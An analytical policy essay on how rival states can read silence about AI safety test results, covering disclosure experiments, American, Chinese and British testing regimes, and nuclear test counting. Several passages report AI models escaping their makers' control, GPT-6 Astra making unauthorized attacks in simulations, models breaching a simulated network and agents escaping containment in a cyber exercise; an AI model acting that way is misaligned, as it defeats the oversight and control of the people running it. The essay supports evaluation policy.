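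Buyers in a market experiment, *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects*, made a similar partial correction. Sellers disclosed one of a gamble's two possible outcomes. Buyers bid less when the seller had chosen which outcome to disclose, but they still paid more, relative to the gamble's expected value, after seeing the higher outcome than after seeing the lower one.

### When the sender may have nothing

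Only a few experiments have left the reader unsure whether the sender has any information. The earliest is by King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*. Investors bid for an asset without knowing whether the seller had information about its value. *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014) describes the experiment's results as consistent with selective disclosure. Farina and Leccese judge that the results of this experiment and a 2003 one by Dickhaut and colleagues both broadly match the theory of Dye, Jung and Kwon. Jin and colleagues are more cautious about such evidence because both experiments used auctions, which can introduce their own biases.

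Jansen and Pollak's own experiment is closer to the situation of rival states, because the reader is a competitor who has to act. Two firms sell in the same market, and each may or may not learn whether demand is high or low. A firm that learns this can tell its competitor or keep quiet. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each wants the other to expect low demand and produce less, so it should disclose low demand and hide high demand. If they compete on price, each wants the other to expect high demand and charge more, so it should do the opposite. In both cases, the players selectively disclosed the information that suited them, and their output and price decisions largely fitted the theory.

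So doubt about whether the sender has a result does not seem to make readers more gullible. But these results may overstate how well readers interpret silence, because the doubt also shrinks the error of a reader who learns nothing from it. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, a reader who treats silence as no news always estimates 0.5 after silence, and senders hide any result below that. If every sender has a result, the right estimate after silence is 0.25, so this reader is off by 0.25. If only half of them have one, the right estimate is 0.42, and the error falls to 0.08.

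A reader who doubts which tests were run can also misestimate q. Farina and colleagues told receivers exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, so that mistaken beliefs about that number could not affect the results. A government, however, has to estimate how much its rival tested. If it sets q too low, it will underestimate the danger, adding to any error from a natural tendency to trust silence too much.

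Readers in these experiments are mostly too trusting, though assuming the worst would also have been a mistake. In the game with secret numbers, silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.7, so a receiver who followed the theory and guessed 1 would have been 0.7 too low. Some senders keep quiet because they haven't thought the game through. Farina and Leccese mention an experiment in which unraveling was still incomplete even though a computer played the receiver, so that no receiver could be naive. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that other researchers have blamed senders who reason too few steps ahead. Other senders keep quiet because they have scruples. In three versions of the urn game, between 9% and 18% of senders tended not to show good balls from a yellow urn, although they could have earned more by showing them.

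The one laboratory sign that readers can be too suspicious of silence comes from an experiment by Avoyan and Onuchic, in which groups of senders decided together whether to disclose an outcome. Observers could be either too skeptical or not skeptical enough, and they were generally more skeptical of the members who had more power over the group's decision. This may be relevant to AI testing, where the developer, the testing body and the government may all have a say in what the public sees.

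### From students to governments

Intelligence staffs have training and watch the same rival for years, but this may not make them better than students at reading silence. In the games, experience helped only when players quickly found out what the sender had been hiding. Players without that feedback were no better after 45 rounds. An intelligence staff is more like these players, because it may wait years to learn what another state withheld, or never learn it. AI could be a partial exception. Once a model is on public sale, a rival can examine it and may find the hazard that the missing result concerned. The rival would then learn something about the model, but not whether the other government had known about the hazard.

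Hostility matters more, and could reverse the students' error. The students knew the true odds and had no history with the anonymous partner whose silence they were reading. A hostile staff may start out thinking the rival's model is more likely to be dangerous, and may also be too sure that the rival tested it. Suppose q is really 0.5 and the test is the imperfect one from the previous section. A reader who starts from a 20% chance of danger should move to 30% after silence, while a trusting reader would stay near 20%. A hostile reader who starts from 50% should move to 63%, but would move to 83% if hostility also led that reader to assume that q is 0.9.

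Governments also face different penalties for error than the players in these experiments. The secret-number game penalized receivers equally for guessing one point too high or one point too low. Officials usually suffer more for dismissing a real danger than for raising a false alarm, so they have a reason to act on the worst case even when their estimate is sound. The experiments therefore do not establish whether a hostile government is likely to be too suspicious or not suspicious enough. In one well-known case, governments were much too suspicious about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

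## The United States in 2026: forty evaluations, few reports and a classified benchmark

A foreign intelligence staff estimating q for American AI tests in 2026 had one official number. In May, when CAISI announced new testing agreements with AI companies, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It had published only a handful of reports. Within weeks, President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

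### Forty evaluations, five reports

In June 2026, the list of CAISI news kept by NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, included four reports on tests of particular models. Two describe joint tests with Britain from when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and two concern models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list leaves out a December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, so there are at least five reports. All three that the center issued as CAISI are about Chinese models.

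Even if all five belong to the 40, the center published only about one result in eight, which is too few for Dye's model to explain easily. In that model, if results are evenly spread, a state that wants to look safe never sets its cutoff above 0.5, so it publishes at least half of the results it holds. Either the center's results were unusually bad, or they went unpublished for some other reason.

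The agreements with developers are a more likely explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Silence about American models was therefore the default before anyone knew how a given model would perform, which is close to blanket silence. It was not a strict rule, since the center published its two joint tests with Britain.

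The Chinese models have downloadable weights, so a rival could check most of the results CAISI has published. CAISI has said little about unreleased American models.

CAISI also has the opposite incentive with these models, because a government gains when its rival's products look weak. A reader in Beijing might suspect CAISI of publishing only the tests on which Chinese models did badly, though the published results are mixed. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models but found that it cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the earlier report, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but found it highly censored in Chinese and weaker than older American models at hacking and software tasks.

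CAISI also states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's, so the choice of benchmarks changed the apparent gap by about half a year. CAISI disclosed its commitment together with the results, so readers have to take it on trust. Only about half of the ability benchmarks in the Kimi report reappear in the V4 Pro report five months later. CAISI may have had good reasons to replace the others, since old benchmarks become too easy, but an outsider can't tell whether it did so before or after seeing the scores.

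For comparison, the V4 Pro report includes scores for American models that were already public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated 32% for V4 Pro. The 71% score is evidence of an American lead, but it also indicates that GPT-5.5 could do more damage in the wrong hands than any other model in the table. A rival therefore can't assume that the American government would want to publish low hacking scores and hide high ones.

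### What a bare count leaves out

The figure of 40 evaluations confirmed that the United States had an active program that tested some models before release. In the earlier example of ten missing results, the most innocent explanation for total silence was that the state had no testing program. The count rules out that explanation for the United States, but it doesn't establish that any particular test took place.

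If the 40 evaluations covered eight models, each tested for five hazards including misaligned behavior (deception or unauthorized action by the model itself), then q for misaligned behavior is 1 for all eight models. If they covered 40 models, each tested only for hacking ability, then q for misaligned behavior is zero. The count would also be the same whether the models passed every test or failed 30 of them, and one model could account for several evaluations if its developer fixed a fault and resubmitted it.

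A chart caption in the V4 Pro report is more informative. CAISI based the chart on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so by the spring of 2026 it had scores for many public American and Chinese models in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A rival could reasonably set q near 1 for tests of these abilities on any leading public model. None of the five areas concerns misaligned behavior, so the caption doesn't help a rival set q for tests of that.

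### The classified benchmark and the secret framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models are above a certain threshold and become "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

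A week later, on June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The framework was complete by August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, its legal basis, the identities of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

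At the end of October the administration refused to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. In early November Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them in the documents it reviewed.

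The government withheld the records but provided a Vaughn index, as it usually must in such lawsuits, describing each record and the reason for withholding it. The index lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. It also describes 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, as messages to AI labs about which partners could have early access to a covered model. Under the order, a model is covered only if its hacking abilities cross the classified threshold. The index therefore suggests that by mid-September the government had judged at least one unnamed model to be above that threshold. This is not certain, because the earliest messages predate the finished framework and officials may have used the term "covered" loosely at first.

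A Vaughn index of test results would be very close to a test inventory, since a rival could learn from it which tests had been run but not how they came out. But Protect Democracy did not ask for test results. If somebody did, the government might keep the rival in doubt by refusing to confirm or deny that it had any, as American agencies sometimes do with secret records.

Control of the testing center has moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office refused Protect Democracy's request. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff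 at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials confirmed in November that the administration had asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The new reporting line also makes blanket silence less credible, because officials who see each result as it arrives could lift the rule at any time and report selectively.

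The center still publishes on testing methods, though it has stopped reporting how particular models did. On November 24 it asked for public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model's help.)

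### What a rival could conclude about each hazard

A rival can be almost sure that the government tests AI models for hacking ability, because the president publicly ordered the tests. It can be slightly less sure that any one model was tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly.

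Suppose the rival thinks there is a 95% chance that the government tested a certain leading model for hacking. The 95% is an assumption, as are the imperfect test and the rival's 20% starting belief that the model is dangerous, both from the earlier examples. Suppose also that the government would like to publish a pass. If it were free to do so, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 6.2 and would raise the rival's belief that the model is dangerous from 20% to 61%.

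But a rule against publishing may be in force. If the rival is 90% sure that it is, q has to allow for the rule and is only 0.095. The ratio drops to 1.08 and the rival's belief ends at 21%. A rival that is already nearly certain the test was run should therefore focus on finding out how strict the rule is, since learning more about the test inventory would hardly change its estimate.

The decision to adopt the rule could itself be evidence that the results were alarming. Officials had completed more than 40 evaluations when they reportedly halted publication. Suppose they had a 60% chance of halting it if the results were alarming and a 40% chance if they were not. The halt would then be 1.5 times as likely in the alarming case, and a rival that had put the chance of alarming results at 20% would raise it to 27%. The rival can count this evidence only once, however many results are missing.

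In June officials could know the results for models they had already tested, but not for models that reached them in the autumn. The rule is therefore closer to true blanket silence for the later models, although a bad result for one model may have led officials to expect the same from its successor.

A rival can also learn about a model's hacking ability from what the government does. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A rival probably learned more about the model from that order than it could have from the absence of a report. Such measures are likely to become public when a model already has customers, but much less likely to when the company hasn't released it.

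There is much less public evidence that the government tests for misaligned behavior. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro do not cover it, and the classified benchmark is for cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. That suggests he expected the companies to do much of this testing themselves.

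The center also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent leader since the last director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. It could therefore easily have left a difficult kind of test to others.

There is reason to think some such testing takes place. A presidential memorandum of June 5 requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are steerable and controllable. The agencies would struggle to do this well without examining how a model behaves, though they might rely on the developer's assurances instead. Developers can also describe government tests in their own release documents, so a rival should read those before concluding that a test never took place.

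If the rival thinks a test for misaligned behavior is 40% likely to have been run, and the government is free to publish, silence raises a 20% belief in danger only to 27%. If the rule is 90% likely to be in force, the belief hardly changes. The rival would end up with nearly the same estimate for misaligned behavior as for hacking, but for different reasons. The rival is almost sure that the government knows how well its models can hack, but can't tell whether the government has tested them for deception.

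Help with biological or chemical weapons probably lies between the two. The draft document on uplift indicates that the center is working on methods that could apply to these weapons. But the June order sets up no benchmark for them, so a rival has less reason than with hacking to assume that every leading model is tested for such help.

### Why the government keeps quiet, and who objects

The October letter gives several reasons for withholding the framework and the list of trusted partners. It says that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, that the list comes from confidential customer lists companies had submitted, and that some of the records contain legal advice or internal deliberation. The government has not publicly explained in comparable detail why it withholds test results.

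The government may have several reasons to withhold results. If a benchmark's questions become public, developers can train their models on them, and the scores lose their meaning. But scores can be published without the questions, as CAISI's V4 Pro report does for a software test whose tasks CAISI keeps private. News of a model's skill at finding software flaws could also alert attackers before the trusted partners have repaired their systems. This justifies a delay, but the case for silence weakens once the repairs are done. Hacking scores may also have military value, which is a more lasting reason to withhold them. None of these reasons applies strongly to a finding that a model does not deceive its operators, which is the kind of result that would reassure a rival most.

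Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the reported halt in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross on June 26. Budd supports the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On this view, silence has a drawback even for a government that cares only about competing with China, because the government gives up the chance to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models.

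Companies outside the framework have a more practical complaint. Axios reported that those not invited to the August briefings still did not know what the framework contained, and that American allies would also have to guess how the process worked. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release in September. Jake Taylor, who set up the testing center and now runs an AI company, calls for public, interpretable safety benchmarks in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

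Most of these critics want to know the rules of testing, which the government could publish without publishing any results. But publishing the rules could affect what a rival infers from silence almost as much as publishing results would. A public framework that named the hazards under test would raise q for those hazards, and one that stated a publication rule would show how much of the silence the rule explains. A government that wants its silence to remain uninformative might therefore keep the list of hazards secret but announce the publication rule. The Trump administration has done nearly the opposite. It announced the cyber benchmark in a public order, while outsiders know of the halt to publication mainly from press reports.

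### Does a state with good results lose by binding itself to silence?

If a state commits to a disclosure policy before it has tested anything, the policy doesn't change the rival's belief on average. Suppose the state always runs the same imperfect test, and the rival starts with a 20% belief in danger. If the state publishes every result, the rival sees a pass 74% of the time and lowers its belief to 3%, and sees a fail 26% of the time and raises its belief to 69%. Its average belief is still 20%, the same as under blanket silence.

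The state may still prefer one policy to the other, because it cares how the rival acts. Suppose the rival speeds up its own military AI program whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. It would always speed up under blanket silence, but would hold back 74% of the time under full publication. If its limit is 30% instead, it would never speed up under blanket silence, but would do so 26% of the time under full publication. So silence helps a state when its rival is fairly relaxed to begin with, and hurts it when the rival is already alarmed. The second situation seems more common between hostile governments, which is an argument against blanket silence on hazards where a state expects good results.

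When a state is silent, the rival's belief stays at 20%. Disclosing a pass would have lowered it to 3% and disclosing a fail would have raised it to 69%, so silence hurts a state that has seen a pass and helps one that has seen a fail. If states could choose a rule of silence after seeing their results, only those with bad results would want it, and the rival would learn to treat the rule as an admission of failure. Unraveling would then apply to the choice of rule, much as it applies to individual results. A state can avoid this by adopting the rule before it tests, or by having a convincing reason for secrecy unrelated to how safe its models are. The American government can point to such a reason for tests of hacking, but has a much weaker one for tests of misaligned behavior.

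Blanket silence also becomes hard to abandon. If the White House had a reassuring result on misaligned behavior in 2027 and published it, the rival would learn that officials make exceptions for good news, and could no longer assume that results for other models were missing only because of the rule. To publish one pass without casting suspicion on the other models, the government would have to release their results of the same kind as well, or show that it had never run those tests.

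## China and Britain: two kinds of partial test report

China and Britain each publish more about their AI tests than the United States does. China's public national standard for testing AI services specifies the number of questions and the pass mark but does not require anyone to publish scores. Britain's AISI publishes many results, some of them embarrassing, but no full list of the models and tests behind them.

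### The Chinese assessment

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must assess its safety and file with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, links the assessment to Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, first set out the technical rules in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded them and took effect in November 2025.

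The standard covers 31 risks in the content that a service produces:

| Group | Risks | Example | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by region of origin | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health | 20 |
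| Unfitness for sensitive uses | 2 | Grossly wrong medical information | 20 |

The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. For the main test, staff draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

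Another test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Each sample contains at least 300 questions. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its model to refuse every sensitive question.

Luck matters little with samples this large. A model that gives clean answers to 88% of the bank would reach 90% on 1,000 random questions no more than about 3% of the time. Who writes and marks the test matters more. TC260 allowed a company to carry out the whole assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company did it in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu's internet company helped draft the 2025 standard.

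The single pass mark can also hide complete failure on some risks. The 14 risks in the last three groups can take up as few as 280 of the 2,000 questions, and the refusal test doesn't have to cover them. A model could give a bad answer to every question on nine of those risks, including danger to someone's health, and still expect to score 91% on the main test.

### What release implies

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of services that have completed filing, without test scores. The standard requires companies to tell users what a service is suitable for, what its limitations are, what models and algorithms it uses, and what personal information it collects. It does not require them to disclose test results.

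A rival can still learn something from the release itself. When a state requires a test before release, q is close to 1 for every released service, and a service that failed should not be on the market. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a service breaks the content rules, and the assessment is as accurate as the imperfect test in the earlier examples. Release then lowers the rival's estimate to 3%, just as a published pass would.

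That figure is too low if companies can retake the test. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, without requiring a new bank for the final assessment. A pass is sound if the improvements are real, but if the company merely repeats the test, a bad service that gets three independent attempts passes at least once 27% of the time. A rival that allows for this should put the chance that the service is bad at 6%.

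The regulator may also approve some services that fail. TC260 allows a verdict that a service only partly meets the requirements, but does not state whether such a service may launch. A standards vendor's page for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as a recommended national standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. If the regulator approved one failing service in ten, release would lower the rival's belief to 5%.

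The rival still can't tell a service that scored 91% from one that scored 99%. If companies don't usually publish their scores, the rival should assume a typical passing score rather than the bare minimum, because companies with excellent scores don't usually publish them either.

A rival learns much less when a Chinese model never reaches the public. The model may have failed, or the company may never have submitted it. TC260 covered only services offered to the public within China, so the assessment does not extend to models that a laboratory uses only internally or that an army runs for itself. These models would probably worry a foreign government most.

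### Severe risks outside the standard

A pass is no evidence about hazards that the assessment does not measure. A model that is good at breaking into computer networks has about the same chance of passing a test on discrimination and defamation as one that can't. Release therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for hacking, so a rival that saw a 20% chance of dangerous hacking ability before the release should still see a 20% chance after it.

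In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these risks. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this guidance. Officials may have lost interest in the subject or decided to deal with it elsewhere, and a foreign reader can't tell which from the omission.

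Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who complained about American secrecy, wants models rigorously tested before release for their ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. If China made such tests compulsory, a rival could infer that every released model had passed, without anyone having to publish anything new. The pass mark would have to be stricter, because a service that produces offensive text in 8% of its answers may be tolerable, but one that gives working instructions for a biological weapon 8% of the time is not.

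Some Chinese institutions voluntarily publish tests of severe risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a technical report on Chinese and foreign models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. It placed none of the models beyond its "red lines", the thresholds for intolerable risk. The models were already available, and their release did not depend on this research. A rival can take the report as evidence that Chinese laboratories know how to run such tests, which raises q somewhat for later models. But if no similar result appears for a new model, the laboratory may simply not have studied it.

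In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Because AISI can test downloadable models itself, China's silence about hacking matters mainly for models that are closed or unreleased.

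### What Britain publishes

A company can release a model in Britain without passing a test like China's. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, although it hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards. A rival therefore can't infer from a model's release in Britain that the model passed a test there, and has to rely on what AISI chooses to publish.

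AISI shared results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Findings also inform AISI's work with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the government's factsheet. Britain's allies may therefore know of a result that a rival can't find.

AISI has since published more about individual models. Between November 2024 and December 2026 it issued at least nine test reports whose titles or summaries identify the models, 13 in all:

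| Date | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test before release, with the United States |
| December 2024 | o1 | Test before release, with the United States |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Misaligned behavior |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking |
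| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking, with the United States |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorized attacks in simulations |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking |

The last of these, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a simulated company network designed to have no way in for an attacker. Both Astra models broke in anyway, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

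Five of the seven reports since 2025 are about hacking, and the other two are about the models' own conduct. None has biology or chemistry as its main subject, although AISI tests models in both fields. A rival that wants to know whether a particular model would help someone build a biological weapon has to rely on the pooled results.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools results from tests of more than 30 systems. By then AISI had named only five models, perhaps a sixth of the total, in the titles and summaries of test reports on its blog. The pooled report does not name models or companies. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get around one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report calls the later system only "Model B", though companies would like to know whose safeguards improved.

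AISI also leaves out some tests. Its self-replication chart shows 11 of the 20 tasks in its own benchmark, and its chart of one cyber range shows three of nine stages. To prevent misuse, it withholds the methods for its most dangerous tests, and it warns that the published results do not reflect every method it uses.

AISI gives the totals of 20 and nine, so readers know how much is missing, but they can't be sure what the omissions mean. An institute that wanted to reassure the public would leave out tasks at which models did alarmingly well, while one that wanted to warn people would leave out the models' failures. The missing stages may also have been too hard for the models of the time, since success rates were still low on two of the three stages that AISI did show.

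Some pooled results do apply to every model in the pool. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system whose safeguards it tested, so no developer can claim to be the exception. Many of its charts plot the best score reached so far, which is an upper limit for all the models tested, although a model that did worse than its predecessors doesn't change the line. When two models passed 60% on the self-replication tasks in the summer of 2025, a rival learned roughly how capable the best models in the pool were, even without knowing which two they were.

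### One average, two different records

An average conceals much more. Suppose an institute has five models, A to E, and four possible tests of each, for hacking, weapons assistance, safeguards and deception. That makes 20 possible tests. It runs 16 of them and announces that the models passed 12, or 75%. A rival is interested only in model A. Either of these records would produce the same announcement:

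| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Failed all four tests | Not tested |
| Models B, C, D and E | Passed hacking, weapons and safeguards; not tested for deception | Passed hacking, weapons and deception; failed safeguards |
| Total | 12 passes, 4 fails, 4 tests not run | 12 passes, 4 fails, 4 tests not run |

In the first record, model A is the most dangerous of the five, and in the second the institute knows nothing about it. In the first record, the institute skipped nearly all the deception tests, but in the second it ran them on every model except A. About 8.8 million different records fit the announcement.

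If the institute also gave separate totals for each hazard, which it could do without naming any models, the rival could tell these two records apart. The first would show four passes out of five for each of hacking, weapons and safeguards, and none out of one for deception. The second would show four out of four for each of hacking, weapons and deception, and none out of four for safeguards. AISI reports by hazard, but it often leaves out how many models took each test.

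### Why a British result may be missing

Most of the senders considered so far publish good results and withhold bad ones, but AISI has published bad ones. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It had already disclosed its failure to contain AI agents in the July cyber exercise, which Dong cited as evidence of how hard it is to keep capable systems under control. If a sender is as likely to publish a fail as a pass, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 however many tests it ran.

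Britain did not build these American models and has less reason than the United States to make them look safe. But AISI depends on developers to give it access voluntarily, so it may hesitate to publish a result that would offend an important one. The weight a rival gives to British silence should depend on how often it thinks AISI withholds results for this reason.

AISI may also have had no access to the model. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

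A rival that hears of the request should lower q for British pre-release tests. If q fell from 0.8 to 0.2, AISI's silence would raise a 20% belief in danger to only 23%, rather than 45%, even if AISI published only passes. AISI appears to have kept some access despite the request. Its December tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards suggest that OpenAI was still giving it more than the public version, though perhaps later than before.

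After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it resumed most of its testing only at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Dye's uninformed seller had no way to prove its ignorance, but an announced pause comes close to such proof. AISI publicly committed to the pause in August, before it could have tested the models that came out in September, so it had no bad results on them to hide. A rival that believes the announcement can set q close to zero for the paused tests during that period.

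### Joint tests

A rival that knows two governments tested a model together also needs to know whether either can publish the result alone or both must agree. Suppose each would want to publish a bad result 30% of the time, independently of the other. A bad result would then stay hidden 49% of the time if either can publish alone, and 91% of the time if both must agree.

In July 2026, AISI published a joint evaluation with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, about a month after the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The American halt was therefore not complete, and the exception made American models look good. A rival that had put the probability of a strict American rule against publishing at 90% now has a reason to lower that estimate.

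AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. In July 2025 AISI presented a joint exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The participants set out to improve testing methods rather than judge the models, so a missing score from such an exercise is weak evidence about a model.

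The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. If its members come to run the same basic tests on every leading model, outsiders could set q for those tests with some confidence without seeing any member's list of tests. Members might then omit the same tests too, so a rival should not count five institutes' silence about deception as five separate pieces of evidence.

### A list without results, or results without a list

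In the earlier example with q at 0.5, silence raised a rival's belief in danger from 20% to 30%. Suppose the state is silent about deception, though free to publish a pass, and now releases a full list of the tests it has run, without results. If the deception test is on the list, the rival's belief rises to 69%, because the state would have published a pass. If it isn't on the list, the belief falls back to 20%. The 30% was the average of 69% and 20%, weighted by a 21% chance that the silent state had run the test.

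If the state has a blanket rule against publishing results, the rival learns nothing about the model from the list of tests. It still learns what the other government knows, which may be useful in negotiations. For example, a government that has tested for deception can't plead ignorance when its rival asks about it.

Results without a full list are more useful for the hazards they cover. A published pass on hacking lowers the rival's belief in that danger from 20% to 3%, but the rival learns little from it about deception. The rival also can't be sure how many times the state tried. If the state ran three versions of the hacking test and would have announced a pass on any of them, the right figure is 6%, as with the Chinese company that repeats its assessment. If a list then showed three versions, and the state was known to publish every pass, a single published pass would imply two fails,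 and the rival's belief would rise to 69%.

China's standard resembles a list showing that every released service passed, without the scores. Its weakness for a foreign government is that it mostly covers content Chinese officials want to keep from the Chinese public. A British analyst can learn from the standard that China's content assessment includes no test for deception, but not whether anyone ran such a test separately.

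A Chinese analyst who reads AISI's reports can better interpret silence about this hazard. AISI has published tests of misaligned behavior on several named models, so the analyst can assume that AISI would want to run the same tests on the next leading model. If no result appears, the analyst should first find out whether AISI had access to the model.

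## Nuclear and missile tests: learning a rival's test list from outside

If a state publishes no list of its tests, a rival can try to compile one from outside. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each counted the other's nuclear explosions and missile launches, including some the other had never announced. Their counts were often good, but how much they could infer from what was still missing varied a good deal.

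### The explosions nobody announced

On December 7, 1993, the US Energy Department disclosed 204 underground nuclear tests that it had kept secret, about a fifth of all American tests. Energy Secretary O'Leary (1993) said in a speech that day, *Openness*, that outsiders had expected only about half as many.

That expectation was close to the number outsiders had found. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, count 1,051 tests. They report that seismic monitoring and other means had already revealed 111 of the 204, largely through the work of Riley Geary, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology. Just before the disclosure, the public record lacked 93 tests, or 9% of the total.

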